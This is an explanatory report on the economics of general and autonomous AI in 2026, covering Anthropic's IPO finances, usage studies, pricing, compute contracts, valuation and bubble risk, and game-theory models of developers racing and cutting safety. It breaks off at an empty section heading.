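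Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers. Two of them each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, but the top five together provided about a quarter, or some $8 billion. Anthropic hasn't named them. Some may be software companies that sell products built on Claude, since Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* reported in 2025 that many code-writing products ran on Anthropic's models. If so, their demand for Claude depends on demand for those products.

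Most of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers spending more. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%. As The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains, this means that customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend $900, even after allowing for those who left. Trailing 12-month revenue rose about 13-fold over the same year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If the two measures are comparable, customers from a year ago provide roughly 70% of today's revenue.

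Customers could be spending more because they have found new kinds of task for the system, or because they give it longer ones. Rolfes emphasises longer tasks. Companies are running more agents, the agents are taking more steps, and each task uses more tokens. There is also some sign that customers are finding new kinds of task. Over half of those who spend $100,000 or more now use both Anthropic's platform for building software and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

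An unknown share of demand may come from rival developers who buy a model's answers to train their own systems rather than to get work done, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic is trying to limit distillation but hasn't disclosed how much revenue comes from it.

### What do people ask for?

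Revenue figures don't show what customers type. For ChatGPT, the best evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The study used language models to classify more than a million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so that nobody had to read them.

Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use, while programming made up only about 4%. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. People were using ChatGPT for a wide range of things, as one would expect if its breadth attracts them.

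Users handed over much less of the work. The researchers classified 49% of messages as "asking", where the user wants information or advice, and 40% as "doing", where the user wants a finished product such as an email or a piece of code. The rest were mostly people expressing themselves. "Doing" made up 56% of work-related messages. But about two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or comment on text the user had supplied, which leaves the system far less to decide than writing from scratch does.

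The *Anthropic Economic Index*, Anthropic's own series of studies, reports chat and business use separately. The September 2025 edition covered about a million conversations on the Claude website and a million exchanges through the interface that businesses build into their software. It classified each one by whether the user delegated the task or worked through it with the model. On the website, the share in which the user gave an instruction and left the model to complete it had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. Through the business interface, 77% of exchanges followed some pattern of delegation. By the January 2026 edition, however, collaboration was slightly more common than delegation on the website.

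The 77% figure partly reflects how businesses use the interface, so it isn't a direct measure of demand for agents. A program that sends the model 10,000 invoices and asks for the date on each one is fully delegating the work, but none of its requests is open-ended. The figure shows that businesses are willing to remove people from individual steps, but not how much of a task they leave unspecified.

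Both studies also count messages rather than dollars. A subscriber's request for a recipe adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue, while a coding agent that works all afternoon may add a good deal to Anthropic's. The studies also predate most of the growth in agents during 2026, so they are better evidence of the variety of requests than of what brings in revenue now.

### Is the money really in coding?

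A sceptic could read the revenue as evidence for building specialised AI. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's rise to its early focus on training models to write code, and Rolfes calls the company's coding agent, Claude Code, the biggest cause of its growth. OpenAI's recent acceleration also owes much to its coding agent, Codex. If customers are mainly buying programming, a company might earn nearly as much from a system that could only program.

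Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was roughly 13% of Anthropic's total, which was about $19 billion a year at its first-quarter rate. Programming as a whole brought in a larger share, because other companies also pay Anthropic to use its models in their coding products. In the September 2025 *Economic Index*, computing and mathematical tasks, the category that includes coding, were by far the largest use, at 44% of exchanges through the API and 36% of conversations on the website.

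Programming is also an unusually broad use. A programmer may ask an agent to read a customer's complaint, find the fault, change the code, test it and explain the change to her colleagues. An agent that writes software can also do the calculations for a budget or sort a folder of documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI now sell such agents for office work, as Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Programming may have come first because software can test so much of it. Catalini and colleagues' theory of checking costs would predict this early success.

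This doesn't prove that customers need one model to do everything. Rolfes points out that a financial company using Claude Code doesn't need medical vocabulary, and he expects models to give more focused answers for each industry. Under the earlier cost model, a use as heavy as programming should also be among the first to justify a specialised system. Businesses give coding agents a goal and let them work, so coding revenue is good evidence that they will pay for AI that accepts open-ended instructions and works autonomously, but weaker evidence that they will pay for a model that covers many fields.

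ChatGPT's consumers, by contrast, ask about almost anything and mostly receive an answer or a draft, which they then use themselves. OpenAI told Bloomberg in late 2024 that ChatGPT subscriptions provided most of its revenue, so people do pay for breadth with little autonomy. The strongest evidence of demand for breadth comes from different customers than the strongest evidence of demand for autonomy. There is much less evidence of demand for a system that would take on nearly any job and finish it alone.

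### How prices affect what companies build

Anthropic charges businesses by the token. In simple terms:

revenue = number of jobs × tokens per job × price per token

Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens of input, the material it reads, and $25 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. A short question that uses 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost about two cents. An agent that takes 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 at each step, would cost about $26 at list prices, more than a thousand times as much, without any discount for reading the same material again.

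A developer that charges this way has a strong reason to build systems that work for a long time. It also earns money from work that fails. In the tests of office work described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempted job and about $350 per completed one, and the customer would pay for every attempt. Competition limits how far a developer can exploit this, because customers can switch to a model that needs fewer tokens.

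With a flat subscription, the incentive is the opposite:

profit per subscriber = monthly fee − (number of jobs × cost of serving each job)

Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic keeps about 44% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, the $26 job costs Anthropic nearly $15 to serve, and a customer on a hypothetical $100-a-month plan would become unprofitable with her seventh job. The true margin is probably somewhat higher, because computing for all purposes, including training new models, took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But under any fixed fee, a subscriber who delegates enough work costs the company more than she pays.

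Companies respond by limiting use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes current prices as partly subsidised and reports that new limits frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. Rolfes expects subscriptions to disappear. Subscriptions still give companies a reason to build broad systems, because a subscriber who uses a system for many kinds of small request is more likely to renew and may cost little to serve.

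OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, which also favours chat. Advertisers pay to reach people who are looking at the screen, and a user who delegates an afternoon's work has no reason to look. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements. Anthropic therefore has more to gain from work done while the user is away.

Customers have begun to notice how much they are spending on AI. Tom Lauricella, who interviewed Rolfes for Morningstar, mentions companies whose spending went from almost nothing to $10 million because it depended on what their programmers did. Rolfes cites Uber as one company that reportedly balked at the cost. Forrester reports that some organisations have already cut back.

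Rolfes thinks the answer is to charge for each completed task. The developer would then bear the cost of failure:

expected profit per attempt = probability of success × price − cost of the attempt

If a customer pays only for successful attempts, and each attempt costs the developer $72 and succeeds 20.6% of the time, the price per success has to exceed about $350 before the developer makes any money. Raising the success rate to 50% would lower that to $144. Charging this way rewards the developer for reliability instead of length. It is hard to apply to open-ended instructions because the developer and customer need to agree on what counts as complete, and the customer may not have said.

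Falling prices haven't yet reduced total spending. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, but it still rose by $5.4 billion. At Vercel, which gives web developers access to AI models, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July while the number of tokens rose 59%, so spending rose 37%. Rolfes calls this the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it overall. One month's data can't show that the lower price caused the extra use, because models were also improving and more companies were trying agents.

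### Do customers get their money's worth?

Spending is evidence of what buyers expect, and they may be wrong. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The effect may still have grown at companies that already had one, and a new system can take more than a year to pay for itself. But if agents raised profits quickly and visibly, the share of companies reporting an effect should have started to rise.

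Adoption across the whole economy has been slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a consistent question in the US Census Bureau's business survey. Anthropic's revenue multiplied over roughly the same period, which fits the evidence that existing customers are using far more. Most firms have yet to adopt AI, and Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that nobody knows how long this will take. Radios went from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade, while washing machines took several decades.

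Software gives the clearest comparison between work done and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the 180% figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

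Part of the explanation may be that people still have to review, combine and test what the agents write. Lower code quality may also contribute. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. Development sped up greatly at first, but the gain faded. The code stayed more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks, which the paper links to the later slowdown.

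This is a problem for a developer that charges by the token, because its customers pay for activity but want results. They will keep paying if the extra output is worth more than the bill, even if output rises less than activity. Suppose a programmer costs her employer $200,000 a year and an agent costs $20,000. If the agent helps her produce 30% more software, and the extra software is as valuable as the rest, the company gains about $60,000 of work for $20,000. If nobody wants the extra software, the company has wasted the $20,000, unless the agent let it produce what it was already selling with fewer programmers. The missing downloads are therefore more worrying than the modest rise in releases. Downloads are an incomplete measure, though, because a tool that a company builds for its own staff may save money without anyone downloading it.

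Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter could be an early sign that customers are reaching this limit. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, because adding back the $600 million would raise the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to stronger competition and a run of models that users disliked.

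OpenAI's results favour the second explanation. Its revenue from businesses reportedly more than doubled during the same quarter, so at least some customers seem to have changed supplier rather than stopped buying. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, while the company has committed to paying for computing power for years.

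## What do investors expect, and how does that shape what is built?

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, although its revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. Most of that price is for work that Claude doesn't yet do. A company that needs investors' money therefore has a reason to promise very broad ability. Once it has committed the money to computing power, it also has a reason to find as many uses for that ability as it can.

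### The $40 trillion market

Companies that sell shares often estimate their addressable market, the total yearly spending or value that their product could compete for. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains no figure under that name. But Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* quotes the company's estimate that knowledge workers, such as lawyers, analysts and programmers, did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as expanding that value by making these people more productive. The estimate equals about a third of the world's economic output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion.

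Other companies have estimated their markets more cautiously. Snowflake, which sells data storage, multiplied the number of possible customers by what each might spend. In 2020, Airbnb added up spending on short stays, long stays and experiences, and arrived at $3.4 trillion. Anthropic went further and counted the value of work that AI could perform, whether or not anyone now buys software for it. This makes Anthropic's figure very hard for an outsider to check.

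Anthropic also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that investment in AI will have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and added that the impact could be greater. IDC's figure is a running total, and spread over six years it would be $3.75 trillion a year, less than a tenth of the value of knowledge work.

Xataka's column *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones* interprets the $40 trillion as roughly the combined pay of the world's knowledge workers, and concludes that Anthropic wants to sell a replacement for the worker instead of a tool. That goes further than Anthropic, which refers to economic value and higher productivity. Still, no software company could claim a market this large if it expected to sell only what businesses now buy as software.

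The prospectus also describes a system that could compete for so much work, which Anthropic calls "powerful AI". Vesti.bg's *Anthropic вижда огромни ползи от AI, но и рискове* summarises it as a system that could match or surpass leading experts in many scientific and professional fields, work alone on complex projects for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots. It would have to accept open-ended instructions, since nobody can specify every step of a project that lasts for weeks. Today's agents are far from this; the best of them completed about a fifth of the office jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI".

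### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had made a similar claim in its own prospectus in May. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, gives the parts:

| Market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Satellite broadband and mobile connections | $1.6 trillion |
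| Consumer AI subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
| Digital advertising | $0.60 trillion |
| Space services | $0.37 trillion |

These estimates exclude China and Russia. AI makes up about 93% of the total, although SpaceX earned most of its $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue from satellite internet. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Targets a Valuation Higher Than Meta and Berkshire Combined* says the $22.7 trillion is roughly 30 times today's market for business software, and that the filing doesn't concretely explain how SpaceX would close that gap.

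Investors also had a more modest forecast. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank for the share sale, suggested that SpaceX's AI revenue could reach $322 billion by 2030, according to The Daily Upside's *The SpaceX IPO Is About Way More Than Just Rocket Ships*. That is about 1.2% of the AI market SpaceX claimed, but it still looks very ambitious because it is about 100 times what the company's AI division earned in 2025.

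### Anthropic's share sale

Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before the sale. The Paypers reports that in early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, then fell 6.4% on 5 November, and the valuation under discussion dropped to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion, with some investors considering $1.1 trillion.

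Anthropic (2026) nevertheless announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders, whom WGCU identifies as the company's founders, and the rest, before fees, went to Anthropic. A group of chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The combined $107.3 billion made this the largest share sale of its kind.

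Trading began the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and the shares closed at $97.17, a gain of 17%. Reported valuations at the close differ because they count different shares. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives about $1.27 trillion for existing shares and $1.75 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which adds shares that employees and others may receive later. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price is also fully diluted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

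Anthropic's share price is only a rough guide to what investors believe about general-purpose AI. Funds that copy a stock index have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of Claude. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate that such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX thinks some other buyers just didn't want to miss out. Some estimates of the company's value fell from $2 trillion to $1.1 trillion within about five weeks, which suggests that the market's mood mattered a great deal, since the technology's prospects can hardly have halved in that time.

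### How much would Anthropic have to earn?

One way to judge a valuation is to ask what revenue a mature company would need to justify it. Investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly profit, so:

required revenue = value of the company / (earnings multiple × profit margin)

If investors pay 20 times earnings and Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, a value of $1.5 trillion requires $75 billion of yearly profit and $250 billion of revenue. That is about 0.6% of $40 trillion. It is also 3.7 times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 multiplied up to a year. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

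| Assumptions for a value of $1.5 trillion | Revenue needed per year | Share of $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times earnings, 30% margin | $250 billion | 0.6% |
| 20 times earnings, 15% margin | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| 40 times earnings, 30% margin | $125 billion | 0.3% |
| 20 times earnings, 30% margin, after five years with a 10% yearly return | $403 billion | 1.0% |

The last row accounts for the return shareholders expect while they wait. If they want 10% a year and receive no dividends, the company has to be worth about $2.4 trillion after five years.

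A margin of 30% is plausible but far from certain. Xataka reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 85% in the first half of 2026, meaning that the direct costs of its sales took only 15% of revenue. This is much better than the 44% that Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, estimated before the prospectus came out. But Anthropic still made an operating loss in that period, largely because it also pays to develop new models. To reach 30%, it would need revenue to grow much faster than those development costs.

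A share of 0.6% sounds easy to reach, which is why a large addressable market is useful in a pitch. It doesn't show that the revenue will come. If AI makes knowledge workers more productive, their employers will pay for part of the gain and keep the rest, and several developers will compete for the payments:

revenue = value of the work × productivity gain × share of the gain paid to AI developers × one company's share of those payments

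If productivity rose by 10%, developers were paid a quarter of the gain, and Anthropic received a quarter of those payments, its revenue would be $250 billion. If each of the three fractions were half as large, its revenue would be about $31 billion, less than half of what Anthropic already earns at its third-quarter rate. The size of the market doesn't determine any of these fractions. For comparison, Airbnb's revenue in 2024 was $11.1 billion, or about 0.3% of the market it had claimed four years earlier.

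### Could a narrower product support the price?

A company that served only one field would need a much larger share of its market. IBTimes UK's comparison implies that businesses spend about $760 billion a year on software, so a company would need a third of that to earn $250 billion. Programming would be a bigger market if the company could charge for labour as well as software. As a rough illustration, if the world has 30 million programmers who cost their employers an average of $60,000 a year, their work costs $1.8 trillion a year, and a developer of coding agents would need revenue equal to 14% of that. This is possible in principle, but investors would find it much harder to believe than 0.6%.

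Breadth also spreads risk. If each of twenty fields had a one-in-five chance of bringing in $60 billion a year, a company that could enter all twenty would earn $240 billion a year on average, while a company confined to one would probably earn nothing. If adapting a general model to each field costs little, as it does for many tasks, investors are paying partly for the option to try them all.

Companies with a narrow focus can also become very valuable. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips and is worth $3.6 trillion, according to Gulf News. But its customers buy many of those chips to train and run general-purpose AI, so its valuation also depends on what investors expect from general-purpose AI. The argument is also about what a company can plausibly promise, and there is still little evidence that customers want one system that does every job alone.

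### How computing contracts affect what companies build

Developers spend much of their capital on computing power, which they often have to reserve years ahead. Anthropic's largest agreements, as thezvi, Mint and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* report them, are:

| Supplier | Agreed spending | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |
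| Google | $111 billion | Payable regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; payable regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | Up to $86 billion | Nvidia chips, to 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Payable regardless of use |

Anthropic has committed to spending more than $475 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to Mint. Agreements to lease chips could take the total above $750 billion. By the time its shares began trading, the company had about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

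Spread evenly over eight years, $475 billion would come to about $59 billion a year, and $900 billion to about $113 billion. To keep computing to no more than half its revenue, Anthropic would need between $119 billion and $225 billion of revenue a year. The real payments won't be even, and some contracts last longer than eight years. But $225 billion is close to the $250 billion in the valuation example, so Anthropic may need to grow roughly as much as its shareholders expect just to keep computing to half its revenue.

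These contracts also change which jobs are worth doing. A company that rents chips by the hour can save money by turning away a job that doesn't cover the rent. If it has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so any job that brings in more than its small extra cost is worth taking. A general system can keep the chips busy with requests of every kind, and agents help because each of their jobs needs so much computing.

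Long (2025), in *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents*, used a calculation for Goldman Sachs to argue that chat alone couldn't justify the data centres that companies were building, and that they needed uses such as agents that consume far more computing. He supposed that people sent chatbots as many queries as they send to Google, about 5 trillion a year. If developers earned roughly half a cent per query, they would make $27 billion a year. He also thought that computing costs could fall 1,000-fold over ten years, in which case answering all those queries would take less than $1 billion of computing a year.

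Anthropic's contracts show the difference in scale. To bring in $59 billion a year at Long's price, a chatbot would have to answer about 11 trillion queries, or 30 billion a day, which is more than twice the number of Google searches. The 100-step agent job described earlier has a list price of about $26, so about 2.3 billion such jobs, or some 6 million a day, would bring in the same amount. Prices for both will fall, but a developer with a large fixed bill has a strong reason to persuade customers to delegate whole jobs.

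This pressure is weaker when computing is scarce, as it was for Anthropic when it had to rent extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. A developer in that position should prefer the jobs that pay most per hour of computing, which may include short answers to valuable questions. A developer with idle chips may put more effort into sales, but it can also use the chips to train a more capable model. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic attributes its growth in usage and revenue to new models, which it releases in a "continuous and overlapping cadence".

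The companies that own the data centres have even more capacity to fill. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware article (2026) that draws on Financial Times figures. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its own plan to about $220 billion. Amazon's contract with Anthropic averages $11 billion a year, only 5% of that amount, so Amazon needs many more customers to use its machines.

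### How much power do shareholders have?

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't vote to change what it builds. A single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's admission that guarding against AI's wider harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". On the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to give in to business pressure.

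Contracts limit Anthropic's founders in a way that votes don't, because the company must pay Google and Amazon what it owes them whatever the board decides. Lenders may limit the founders further, since they generally want dependable revenue. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes Anthropic's debt will earn an investment-grade rating, which would lower its borrowing costs.

The share sale creates pressure to earn a return, but it also means Anthropic can afford to delay a product. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November sales added roughly $105 billion before fees. Together, these would cover spending of $59 billion a year for about four years with no revenue, or $113 billion a year for about two.

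### When AGI was a term in a contract

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, tied commercial rights directly to general ability. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

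This gave the two companies opposite interests. Microsoft gained from systems that were as capable as possible without counting as AGI, while OpenAI could free itself from the licence by declaring that it had reached AGI. This made the vague definition of AGI a serious problem. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test a year earlier, under which OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in total profits. That test measures something different from the charter's definition. A very lucrative coding agent might pass it without being able to do most kinds of work, and competition might keep prices too low for a truly general system to pass.

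The companies have since removed most of the clause's effect. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel verified one. Verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026, they announced that those payments would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a fixed total. OpenAI now has much less to gain from calling a system AGI, so its incentive to build one depends more on what customers and investors will pay.

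### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, prices rise far above what future profits could justify. Sceptics point first to the amount of construction. If the equipment that the four technology companies buy in 2026 lasts six years, replacing it will cost about $121 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's reported run rate in September add up to about $118 billion. The comparison is crude, because buildings outlast chips and the companies use much of the equipment for their own products. But the companies also plan to keep building, so the yearly cost will rise.

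Sceptics also doubt that customers benefit enough to keep paying. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Cheaper open-weight models add to the doubt because they may force developers to cut prices before revenue has grown enough.

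Another worry is circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's chips. The chip maker can report $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Anthropic has several relationships of this kind. Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic in November, and Anthropic rents Nvidia's chips through other companies. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models. Google also owns about 6% of SpaceX, which rents data centres to both Google and Anthropic.

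But circular financing can't explain most of Anthropic's business. The $26 billion that the chip and cloud companies invested in November is only about 5% of the $475 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing. Thousands of large customers provide most of its revenue. The greater danger is that if Anthropic's sales fell short, its suppliers could lose a major customer and the value of their shares in it at the same time.

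Gary Marcus, who doubts that neural networks alone can become reliable, sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. thezvi, who quotes the remark, considers the projections modest in many ways and would bet on them if Marcus offered odds that matched his confidence. Reliability matters here because a developer can hardly earn hundreds of billions of dollars from unsupervised work if customers have to check it all.

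There is good evidence that Anthropic does not survive by burning investors' money. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had 93% of that amount. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the period came mostly from an accounting rule that applied to notes it had issued to borrow money. The notes convert into shares, so they rose in value as the company did, and Anthropic had to record that rise as a loss. Its computing costs also fell from $2.50 to less than 50 cents per dollar of revenue in just over a year, according to Xataka.

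These figures show that Anthropic has a real business, but investors could still be paying too much for it. Talley Leger, a strategist at The Wealth Consulting Group, is optimistic about AI for businesses but still advised against buying the shares at any price. SpaceX's shares show how unsettled opinion is. They rose from $135 to more than $200 after its June listing, fell to about $108, and had returned to near $135 by November.

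Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested early in Anthropic, asked for $5 billion of shares in the November sale while reducing the firm's holdings in companies that make chips and build data centres. He gains if the shares rise, but there is a sensible argument for this combination. If the industry has built too many data centres, AI developers will pay less for computing. Anthropic would benefit less than a developer that rents computing as needed, because many of its contracts oblige it to keep paying for years.

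If share prices collapsed, developers would find it harder to raise money for more general systems whose returns are distant and uncertain. They would probably put more effort into products that already sell, such as coding agents, and into cheaper specialised models for heavily used tasks. They would still have to pay for the computing power they had reserved, so they would probably also look for any other work that could use it.

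## Does competition push developers further than they would choose to go?

Developers face pressure from rivals as well as from computing costs. Even if every company would rather spend longer testing an agent, each may release early because it expects the others to. The companies' statements and actions in 2026 largely fit this description. Some delayed training or releases on their own, but only by weeks or a few months, and the gap between the leading American companies is seldom longer than that.

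### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

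A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e is roughly the share of its expected profit it would lose if a competitor succeeded first.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If n teams all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the cost, which gives:

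s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls as more teams join the race and as each team cares more about not losing. It rises with µ, because the more ability decides the race, the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

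| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of µ, so only the pattern matters. The danger is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is higher. Adding teams then reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

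AI companies publish test scores and customers can try rival models within days, so the last column is closest to today's market. In that column, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1, so the team is less careful when its rival is close behind.

### What changes when companies can check on each other?

Suppose two companies can each release a new agent now or spend three months fixing its faults. If both delay, they sell better products and pay for fewer accidents. The profits below are invented.

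| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $12 billion |
| A releases now | A earns $12 billion, B earns $2 billion | A earns $6 billion, B earns $6 billion |

Developer A earns more by releasing now whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release now and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

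Promising to wait doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. Inspections can remove this incentive. Suppose inspectors catch a company that secretly continues with probability v, early enough for the other company to release too, so that each earns $6 billion. A company that cheats then earns an average of $(12 − 6v) billion, compared with $10 billion if it keeps its promise. The pause holds if v is above one third. If releasing alone earned a company $30 billion instead of $12 billion, v would have to be above about 83%.

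Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gave reasons to expect a low v. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* (龙) reports Anthropic's arguments that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that a developer who continued in secret might take the lead. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds Anthropic's view that a company slowing down alone would only change which company led. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

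*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the table: companies gain more from joint restraint (the $10 billion), lose less by holding back alone (the $2 billion), gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint (the $12 billion), or do worse when nobody holds back (the $6 billion). The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate.

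In this example, A earns more by releasing even if it is certain that B will wait, so trust alone can't secure a pause. But if customers or courts punished early releases so that releasing alone earned only $9 billion, A would do better by delaying whenever it thought B was more than 80% likely to delay. If, in addition, delaying alone earned $5 billion instead of $2 billion, a probability above 50% would be enough.

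### Is there only one winner?

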